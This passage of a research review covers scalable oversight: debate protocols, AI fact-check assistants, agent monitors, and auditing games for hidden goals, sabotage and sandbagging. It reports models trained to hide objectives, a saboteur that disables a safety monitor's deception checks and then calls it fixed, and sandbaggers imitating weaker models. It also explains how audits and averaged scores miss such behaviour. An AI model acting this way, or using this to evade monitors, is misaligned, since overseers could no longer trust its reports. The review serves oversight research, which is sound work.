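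Poor searching was also part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant who followed the rest could spend the whole 20 minutes confirming minor points that were true. The weak judges in this study therefore failed at both skills, because they looked in the wrong places and then treated the lack of contrary evidence as support.

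Recchia and colleagues also question an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less accurate. They may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but someone using it isn't really judging the model's claims.

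### Evidence without a verdict

If people rely too much on an AI's conclusion, one remedy is to show them its evidence and hide the conclusion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with online workers who checked whether sentences written by Gemini were true. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time and did worse than the workers.

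The researchers then tested whether this assistant could still help people on the sentences where it was the worse judge. They split workers into ten groups and showed each a different part of the assistant's output, or none of it. Workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the search results and chosen quotations. No other version gave a reliable improvement.

The verdicts explain much of the difference. Workers who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. Workers who saw only the quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers. Showing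 workers two opposing arguments from the assistant, a very short debate, neither misled nor helped them. Raw search results without chosen quotations did not help either, so the benefit probably came from the selection.

This qualifies the condition that a critic must be a better judge than the person or model it helps. The assistant was worse than the workers at deciding whether these sentences were true, but it could still find quotations that helped them decide. The workers benefited only when they got the quotations without the assistant's judgment. Elasky and colleagues did not test a critic that gave evidence without its opinion.

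The benefit did not last. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence levels now made workers less accurate than they were unaided. Practice may have taught them to find good evidence themselves, which would have made the assistant's main contribution redundant. The study did not measure searching separately, so they may also have become better at reading what they found.

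### Organizing the record of a long run

A fact-checker weighs a few quotations, but someone reviewing an AI agent may face a book-length record with the relevant facts scattered across messages, code and test results. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) test whether organizing this material helps a monitor, a model that looks for decisions the user should check.

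The evidence-grounded behavior graph uses an ordinary program, not a language model, to organize the record. The program splits the record into small pieces, notes where each came from, and groups pieces that belong to the same activity. For a coding session, a group contains the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's report. The program also links related groups, such as two parts of the code where one calls the other. The monitor then reads the result and judges what matters.

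Sun and colleagues tried this with eight models on three sets of 100 cases. In one set, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its documentation but passed the existing tests, and the monitor had to find and explain them. In another, the monitor read part of a real coding session and had to name the decision the user later objected to, without seeing the objection. In the third, the monitor had to identify important rules that the program followed but its documentation left out.

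On the altered programs, the graph helped monitors find the changes much more than understand them. Averaged over the eight models, the score for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56, while the score for describing the change correctly rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first score rose from 0.46 to 0.67 and the second did not change. The two scores use different scales, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Even so, the researchers conclude that retrieving evidence and understanding a decision remain distinct, and this result is some of the most direct evidence that finding and judging are separate skills.

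The coding sessions are a better test of whether presentation alone can improve judgment, because monitors got essentially the whole record however it was presented. Three models had to distinguish 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising from 50 that did not.

| Monitor | Record | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it should not | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% | 2 |
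| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organized | 94% | 84% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Organized | 58% | 30% | 28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organized | 54% | 16% | 38 |

All three monitors were close to guessing when they read the original record. Organizing the record made them better at telling the two kinds of session apart, although GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged almost everything. The individual percentages are imprecise because there were only 50 sessions of each kind, but all three monitors improved on both measures.

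These monitors were all language models, and nobody has yet tested whether human reviewers also do better with the organized record. Sun and colleagues built the method into OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex discovered that data reserved for testing had leaked into the training set, and told the user that the apparent improvement was not real. Without the added review, Codex had not mentioned the problem. Users still have to decide whether to believe such a warning, and the experiments with human raters suggest that they will judge it better if it comes with the relevant lines of the record.

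## Can weak overseers ask the right questions?

In most of the experiments so far, someone other than the judge chose what the judge would see. An overseer can also ask for evidence directly, by questioning a model or requesting a check. Debate theorists have worked out when a few well-chosen questions are enough, usually assuming that a capable debater asks them. Weak judges who ask their own questions have done much worse.

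### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what its words mean halfway through a debate. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if its opponent challenges the first claim, and 5 and 7 if its opponent challenges the second. Each list looks fine because the debater puts 5 in whichever half is being challenged.

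Cross-examination lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which half is under attack. The opponent can ask the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it says no, 7 is the only prime in the upper half. If it says yes, either the argument counts 5 twice or the lower half contains only two primes. The debater can't change its answer later without contradicting its copy.

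Because nobody can save a copy of a person, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) suggests that debates between people rely on questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. It also reports that cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The judge asks none of the questions. The opponent has to know which question will expose the trick, and the theory assumes it has unlimited computing power to work that out.

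### How little the judge has to inspect

When the opponent is that capable, the judge has to do only a tiny share of the work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits (ones and zeros) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly, a number they call the debate query complexity.

In their main procedure, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a long computation. Each step is a simple logical operation on two earlier values. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts the result or gives the number of one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it, and checks the operation. For a computation with *m* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

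Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. They estimate around 20 bits for a million-bit input. No procedure can reduce this number much if the answer depends on the whole input, even if the judge chooses at random what to read.

All but three of the bits the judge reads are used by Bob to locate the faulty step. The judge only has to check one operation on two values, while Bob has to find one bad step among a million. The proof assumes that he can always find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result still holds when debaters have limited computing power.

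### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran into this limit in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides knew had to be wrong somewhere, though neither could say where.

Their example is RSA-2048, a huge number that quick tests show is not prime, although its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because none is smaller than some number *X* and none is larger. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and a judge who examines one of them will almost certainly find no factor there.

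The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions and only one is false, so checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

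A judge can't reject every long argument in which the other side suspects a mistake, because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest debater can always say that one of the steps is probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might recognize the dishonest argument in the RSA-2048 case, where the honest proof is visibly easier to check, but they were less hopeful about physics. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they had been studying, and two honest arguments had about 30 parts each before they were half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single part to side with the honest debater on it.

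Experts may also know from long experience that an answer is right, without being able to break their reasons into steps a layperson can follow. A model could be in the same position.

This is a failure to find evidence, and it affects the strong debaters as much as the weak judge. Even a judge who could check any single step perfectly would not know which step to check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make them wrong.

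### Arguments that survive a few errors

Later theorists have mostly worked on robust arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and her reward is larger the further off Bob was, if she got the direction right.

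Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. So she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this, on average over many questions, with computing power comparable to Alice's. However, their bound on his work grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so it is useful only when Alice splits a claim into a few parts at a time. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which they traced to the definition of a robust argument and corrected in the July 2026 version.

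Bob can also defeat a correct argument by doubting each part of it slightly, so the guarantee for an honest Alice requires what the researchers call stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. An argument that needs all of its 20 subclaims to be true has a *ρ* of 20, so a 2% doubt about each can add up to a 40% doubt about the conclusion. If the conclusion needs only a majority and two thirds of the subclaims support it, *ρ* is 4 and the doubt is at most 8%. The procedure rejects a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable.

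*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem. Alice again splits her claim and states which parts are true. Bob can either show that too few errors would be enough to overturn the conclusion, in which case Alice loses, or pick one part to debate further.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. Eleven random picks would catch her about 96% of the time. If she says that only 50 support it, a single bad paper could make the claim false and Bob would have to check all 50, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive to one error.

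This is encouraging for a weak overseer because, if the argument is robust, Bob can ask questions at random instead of guessing where the error is. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, not just on average. But the number of attempts he needs multiplies with each added layer of subclaims. With three layers and a one-in-four chance at each, a single attempt catches a lie one time in 64, and Bob needs about 190 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for more verdicts.

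### Judges who question debaters and consultants

Letting judges ask questions has helped little. Khan and colleagues ran some debates in which human judges could question the debaters between rounds, and others in which the judges only read the finished debate. Accuracy was the same in both. In a separate test with 400 questions, GPT-4 Turbo questioned the debaters and language models gave the verdicts. This questioning lowered accuracy for every judge.

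Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. One likely reason is that a judge who has never seen the story doesn't know to ask for the useful quotations that honest debaters often overlooked. Questions that debaters ignored contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts.

Questions should matter more in consultancy, where no opponent will challenge a misleading answer. Khan and colleagues tested consultancy with human judges, with either GPT-4 Turbo or the judge questioning the consultant. This comes close to changing who finds the evidence while keeping the judge the same. They found no significant difference, but the test used only 47 stories, and both questioners may have been poor. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the questioner had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Only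 14% involved a judge who trusted a consultant with no plausible evidence. When questioning produced no evidence, judges could not tell whether the consultant was hiding any.

Longer questioning made language model judges more accurate in consultancy. But it made both honest and dishonest consultants less persuasive, so part of the effect may have come from judges becoming more skeptical in general.

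Kenton and colleagues also let their model judges question the consultant. When consultants chose which answer to defend, the judges still found wrong choices as convincing as right ones. The judges caught far more of the wrong choices when an opponent argued the other side than when they relied on their own questions.

### When a few fact checks make a judge worse

Debaters and consultants have reasons to mislead a judge, so a neutral source might be more useful to question. In April 2026, a researcher tested this with debates about three invented continents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a page about each continent and 106 questions in total, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. To answer correctly, a reader had to combine several facts.

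Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the relevant page, debated each question three times. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, did not have the page. It could pick assertions from the debate and ask a fact checker, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, whether the page supported them. The checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

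| Fact checks allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for the larger judge with 20 checks, which comes from only 39. That is too few to show that a large number of checks solves the problem. A judge with a true error rate of 5.3%, the rate measured with five checks, would make no mistakes in 39 debates about 12% of the time. The larger judge also had little room to improve, because it made only six mistakes without any checks.

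The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker had called it false. For example, the judge asked whether one side had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The page recorded the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no". The judge had worded its question carelessly, but the mistake came mostly from the checker, which gave the judge bad evidence.

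The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of the cases it got wrong, it checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, then took the checker's confirmation as a reason to believe the whole argument. Choosing that statement was a failure of elicitation, and treating its truth as support for the conclusion was a failure of judgment. Avoiding either failure would have prevented the mistake.

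A judge with only one or two checks seems to give them too much weight. Each side had already made several claims and replies in the debate, so a single "yes" or "no" about one of them should rarely have settled the question. An overseer limited to a few checks may therefore do better with none, unless it can tell which facts the answer depends on.

### Models that have to ask for the facts

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive reasoning, where a model receives all the facts it needs, from active reasoning, where it has to ask for them. Its benchmark for active reasoning, AR-Bench, has three kinds of puzzle. The model either questions five suspects to find a murderer, asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event, or guesses a four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess at the number, it learns how many digits are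 in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place.

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and QwQ-32B. GPT-4o found the number in only 35% of games, and people did far better. Each model had 25 rounds, which was ample time to get the evidence, since a systematic player never needs more than seven guesses. Some models misunderstood the feedback from earlier guesses and so failed to use the evidence they had. Across the puzzles, models often asked vague or repetitive questions.

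For the detective cases and the yes-or-no puzzles, the benchmark also scores the questioning separately from the final answer. Zhou and colleagues listed the key questions for each puzzle in advance and measured how many of them could be answered from the conversation so far. Models' scores on this measure rose 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25, so letting a poor questioner ask more questions has limited value.

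Training did not help much either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on questions that had raised the progress score, and one method left the model unable to solve any of the number puzzles. The small investigator described earlier improved far more with training, but it had a specified behavior to look for and practiced on the target itself. All eight models tested in AR-Bench are well behind current ones, so a model released in 2026 would probably score much higher.

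### How many checks justify a verdict

An overseer also has to know when to stop asking. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person has checked enough to accept a model's claim. In their procedure, each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once there is enough. The person rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

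To limit the chance of accepting a false claim, the person needs upper bounds on how often a check will pass a false claim, however cleverly the model answers, and on how often they will carry out a check incorrectly. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence, though they can help the person decide what to check next.

Choosing checks at random can supply the first number, because the model then can't steer the person away from a problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organizer who checks a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. This guarantee is real but weak, since the organizer would have to check 190 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding it. The claim that there are no conflicts depends on every requirement, so it is as fragile as the argument that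 depended on 50 of 99 papers.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true one passes 97% of the time because the model sometimes answers badly and the person sometimes makes mistakes. Then 3% of false claims and 86% of true ones pass all five of five checks. With ten checks, those rates fall to 0.1% and 74%. No number of checks would accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. If true claims passed each check 98% of the time, five checks would just be enough.

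Breaking a review into smaller checks can make each one easier to carry out correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can meet both targets when one large check with the same total effort can't, if the small checks are easy enough. How easy they are for people is unknown. In the team's simulations, a second language model acted as the reviewer, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

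The team cites one discouraging experiment with people, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The theorems about debate assume that such verdicts are correct.

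## Where auditing games are lost

In an auditing game, the investigators have to choose the questions, read the answers, think of an explanation and give a verdict themselves. The organizers planted the flaw, so they can often see where losing investigators went wrong.

### People and agents in the same game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal related to reward hacking and to keep that goal secret. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and no team can repeat the exercise because it would already know the answer.

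An AI agent can play auditing games as often as its developers like. In July 2025, Anthropic described an automated investigator that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which give information about the network's internal workings. In one run, the output of an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then tested and confirmed.

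The agent found the hidden goal in only 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. This starts as a problem with how the agent forms hypotheses, but soon affects what evidence it elicits too. An agent that decides early that a model is a flatterer will spend its remaining questions on flattery and may never see evidence of anything else.

Anthropic partly solved this by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Separate runs can fixate on different ideas, one of which may be right. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, and the combined answer was right whenever at least one run was, four runs would succeed 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%, of the time, and ten runs 75%. If Anthropic combined many more than four runs, as its description suggests, either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or combining the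 findings lost some right answers.

Researchers told another of Anthropic's agents which behavior to look for, and it had to build a test that distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The two tasks used different models and different scoring, so 13% and 88% are only roughly comparable. But the gap fits the idea that much of the difficulty in an open-ended audit is working out what to look for.

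Access to evidence also mattered, since Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test.

### What AuditBench measures

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models instead of one. It covers 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattery, show up in nearly every answer, others only in particular situations. For example, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appears to be producing synthetic data (artificial text used to train models).

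For each behavior, the team trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for 56 models in all. Two versions learned the behavior from example conversations, and two learned it from invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to admit to the behavior, using a milder method on one version of each pair and a stronger method on the other. Before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

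The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and rewrite the target's standing instructions, and it usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and it won if any was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, so every overall success rate below comes from 896 runs.

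This scoring makes the verdict unusually easy. An investigator with ten guesses doesn't have to decide which one is right, and it can't accuse a harmless model because every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior. The success rates therefore mostly measure how well the investigator finds evidence and forms hypotheses.

Three of the tools make the target produce text outside its usual role, where it may be more likely to reveal its secret. With text completion, the target continues raw text. With user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues from there.

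| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
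| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The first three tools did not help when the investigator used them by itself, but success rose by 16 to 23 points when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results. The investigator was the same model in both cases, so it most likely improved because it had better evidence.

For example, the investigator rarely discovered through chat that one target praised Anthropic researchers. But when the second model had the target write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies and noticed the favoritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

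Interpretability tools also helped in some cases. One model expresses skepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On one version of this model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can label. The features for this model included AI governance and regulation, which gave the investigator topics to ask about. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe a network's activity in words, and in 15 runs each with two of the tools that used a second model.

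How a model had learned its behavior mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On that harder group, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. The lead of the best tools in the table comes mostly from the models trained on documents, so a developer can't assume those tools would help with a model that hides its behavior better.

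Another experiment with AuditBench models kept the same reader and improved only the evidence. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) took the group of models that had been easiest to audit and trained ordinary Llama models to imitate their answers to everyday requests. These "students" picked up the hidden behavior but concealed it less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read three randomly chosen answers from a student or an original and had to describe the hidden behavior without a list of options. With the instructions that produced the most confessions, it identified at least the general topic 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the originals. When answers are frank enough, then, a reader can often think of the right explanation after seeing only a few of them.

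### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A low success rate in AuditBench could mean that a tool found nothing, or that the investigator made poor use of what the tool found. To distinguish these, Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the investigator and had another model judge whether the tool's output contained information that would identify the true behavior. They call the mismatch between these results and the investigator's success the tool-to-agent gap, and give three explanations for it.

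Investigators lose some auditing games because they fail at elicitation, either using their tools too little or using them badly. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered the investigator a text completion tool, it never tried the tool in two thirds of the runs. Some behaviors came out reliably when a second model wrote the prompts for this tool, but the investigator found them only about 15% of the time when it had to write the prompts itself. With prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

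Another explanation is that some tools distracted the investigator. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, comes with prepared scenarios, most of which give a model an opportunity for serious sabotage. The team ran 106 of them on each target and gave the investigator the 50 transcripts that Petri scored as most concerning or bizarre. Few of the AuditBench behaviors relate to sabotage, but investigators that read the summaries of these transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself.

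The summaries still helped with some behaviors. With them, the investigator noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users who were wrong, up from 17 without them. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, however, the number fell from 60 to 37. The investigator relied on the Petri transcripts, which were not false, instead of exploring by itself.

Honesty steering was more harmful because it produced false evidence. This tool changes the target's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, and the investigator sees the steered answer beside the normal one. Steered models often falsely confessed to bad behavior, and the investigator followed up on these confessions. On the group of models easiest to audit, honesty steering lowered success by 11 points, while Petri lowered it by 5.

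The remaining explanation is that the investigator fails to form the right hypothesis, and the paper has two examples. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes the expected test answers into its code and presents this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which point to the right area. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model was hardcoding test answers. The other model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

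Better questions would have helped the investigator with the first model but not with the second. The programming features in the first were only a hint, and the investigator needed a further test to get decisive evidence. With the peppy model, the investigator already had a description of the behavior and only needed to take it at face value.

Having a second model write the prompts largely removes the problem of underused tools. This raised the overall success rate by up to 23 points, which gives some idea of how much the problem matters. We have no comparable figure for hypothesis formation. Getting one would take an experiment like the one suggested earlier, in which the investigator receives a list of possible explanations.

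Training can also make the same small model a better auditor, as Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report.

### How averaging can hide the evidence

Large audits run into a different problem. One of Anthropic's July 2025 agents held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for anything worrying. It did most of the searching and found 7 of the 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models, but a person still had to do part of the judging by reviewing the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

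In the saboteur audit, an automated agent also tried to draw the overall conclusions. Treutlein and colleagues had trained three Claude models as saboteurs. One was blatant and two were subtler, but none had learned to hide what it was doing. An internal version of Petri tested the saboteurs and the two harmless models in about 700 scenarios. It scored and summarized each transcript, then produced average scores and an overall report for each model.

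Some of the evidence was very clear. In one transcript, a user asked the blatant saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model edited the monitor so it no longer checked for deception or self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed. In another transcript, one of the subtler saboteurs refused to release a model without authorization, which was the right thing to do. But in its private reasoning, it wrote that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that refusing might earn it trust if the situation was a test.

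The agent's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but its overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur and missed the other two. The overall report left out incriminating examples from the transcript summaries, and the high scores had little effect on the averages, possibly because all five models also misbehaved in many minor and erratic ways.

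An average can hide this kind of evidence. As an invented example, suppose an auditor scores 400 transcripts per model on a ten-point scale, and ordinary transcripts average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur behaves like a harmless model in 392 transcripts and commits open sabotage in the other eight, each of which scores 9. Those eight raise its average by only 0.13. The averages of two identical models would typically differ by about 0.14 by chance, so comparing averages wouldn't expose the saboteur. But an auditor who sorted the transcripts by score and read the top twenty would probably find most of the eight.

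The human auditor in the experiment did roughly this, reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behavior. He found that a high score for bizarre behavior was also a useful guide. He identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

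One of the harmless models, while acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report, so the auditor couldn't condemn a model on the basis of one bad transcript alone. The auditor looked for other clear examples of sabotage by the harmless models and could not substantiate any. The agent could already read a transcript correctly, but deciding how much a single bad transcript should count is a separate task that requires judgment.

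The audit was easier in some ways than a real one might be, because the saboteurs sometimes acted openly, stated their plans in their reasoning and sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. It was harder in another way, because the harmless models misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as that model, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. Average scores are therefore less useful for finding saboteurs when harmless models misbehave more.

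Reading the worst transcripts also wouldn't catch every kind of sabotage. If a model does only slightly worse work than it could, the flaws in each transcript look like honest mistakes, and the evidence is in its overall performance. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors investigate this kind of pattern effectively.

### Harmless models that look guilty

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game tested this harder case with human investigators. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. It also gave some models odd habits that didn't affect their test scores, so that harmless models would look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. At first it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a network's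 internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models.

The table, based on *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, shows how confident the investigators were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
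| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The investigators were right about one model after the first phase and two after the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three right answers on average.

The investigators missed Cedar at first because its transcripts contained almost nothing suspicious. Its makers had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, including the probabilities that model assigned to each possible next word. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered 8 instead of 11, a mistake a weak model might easily make. The investigators wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." Reading the same transcripts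 more carefully probably wouldn't have helped, so they failed because they didn't get decisive evidence.

The three false alarms were failures of judgment. The investigators had no decisive evidence against Baobab, Maple or Yew, but were more than 90% confident that each was sandbagging. Odd behavior from Baobab and Maple made their ordinary results look suspicious. Yew's makers had added layers that did nothing, so a small model performing normally looked like a larger one performing badly.

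The investigators also had trouble combining conflicting evidence. The probes correctly detected deception in one of the sandbaggers, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions. But double negatives and similar habits also triggered the probes, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to give them much weight.

Training gave the investigators the evidence they had lacked about Cedar. Its scores rose sharply after they trained it on a single correct example, and they changed their minds. They ran out of time before they could try this on Yew, or on Oak with the hacking exercises. Later analysis suggested that training would have exposed Oak and made Yew look less suspicious. Baobab would have been harder to judge because training also raised its scores on some tests, even though it had never been holding back.

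Each audit had five models. In the saboteur audit, the human auditor caught all three bad models and cleared both harmless ones, but in the first phase of the sandbagging game, the investigators caught one of the two bad models and accused all three harmless ones. Part of the difference is that a single wrong answer can't prove sandbagging the way a single openly destructive act can prove sabotage. The rest is that someone was trying to fool the investigators in the sandbagging game. Because the three false alarms came from one team facing models designed to look guilty, they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate in an ordinary audit. They do show a kind of error that AuditBench cannot detect, because it has no harmless models.

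### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The main objection to all of these games is that researchers planted the flaws, and flaws that arise naturally may behave differently. They could be harder or easier to find.

Real audits might be harder than auditing games because training a model on one narrow behavior leaves traces inside the network that simple interpretability tools can detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a concerning behavior that emerged more diffusely might leave less obvious traces. Their best tool, text completion, worked especially well on models that had learned their behavior from documents, which are raw text. Treutlein and colleagues also warn that their saboteurs may have revealed their plans only because of how they were trained.

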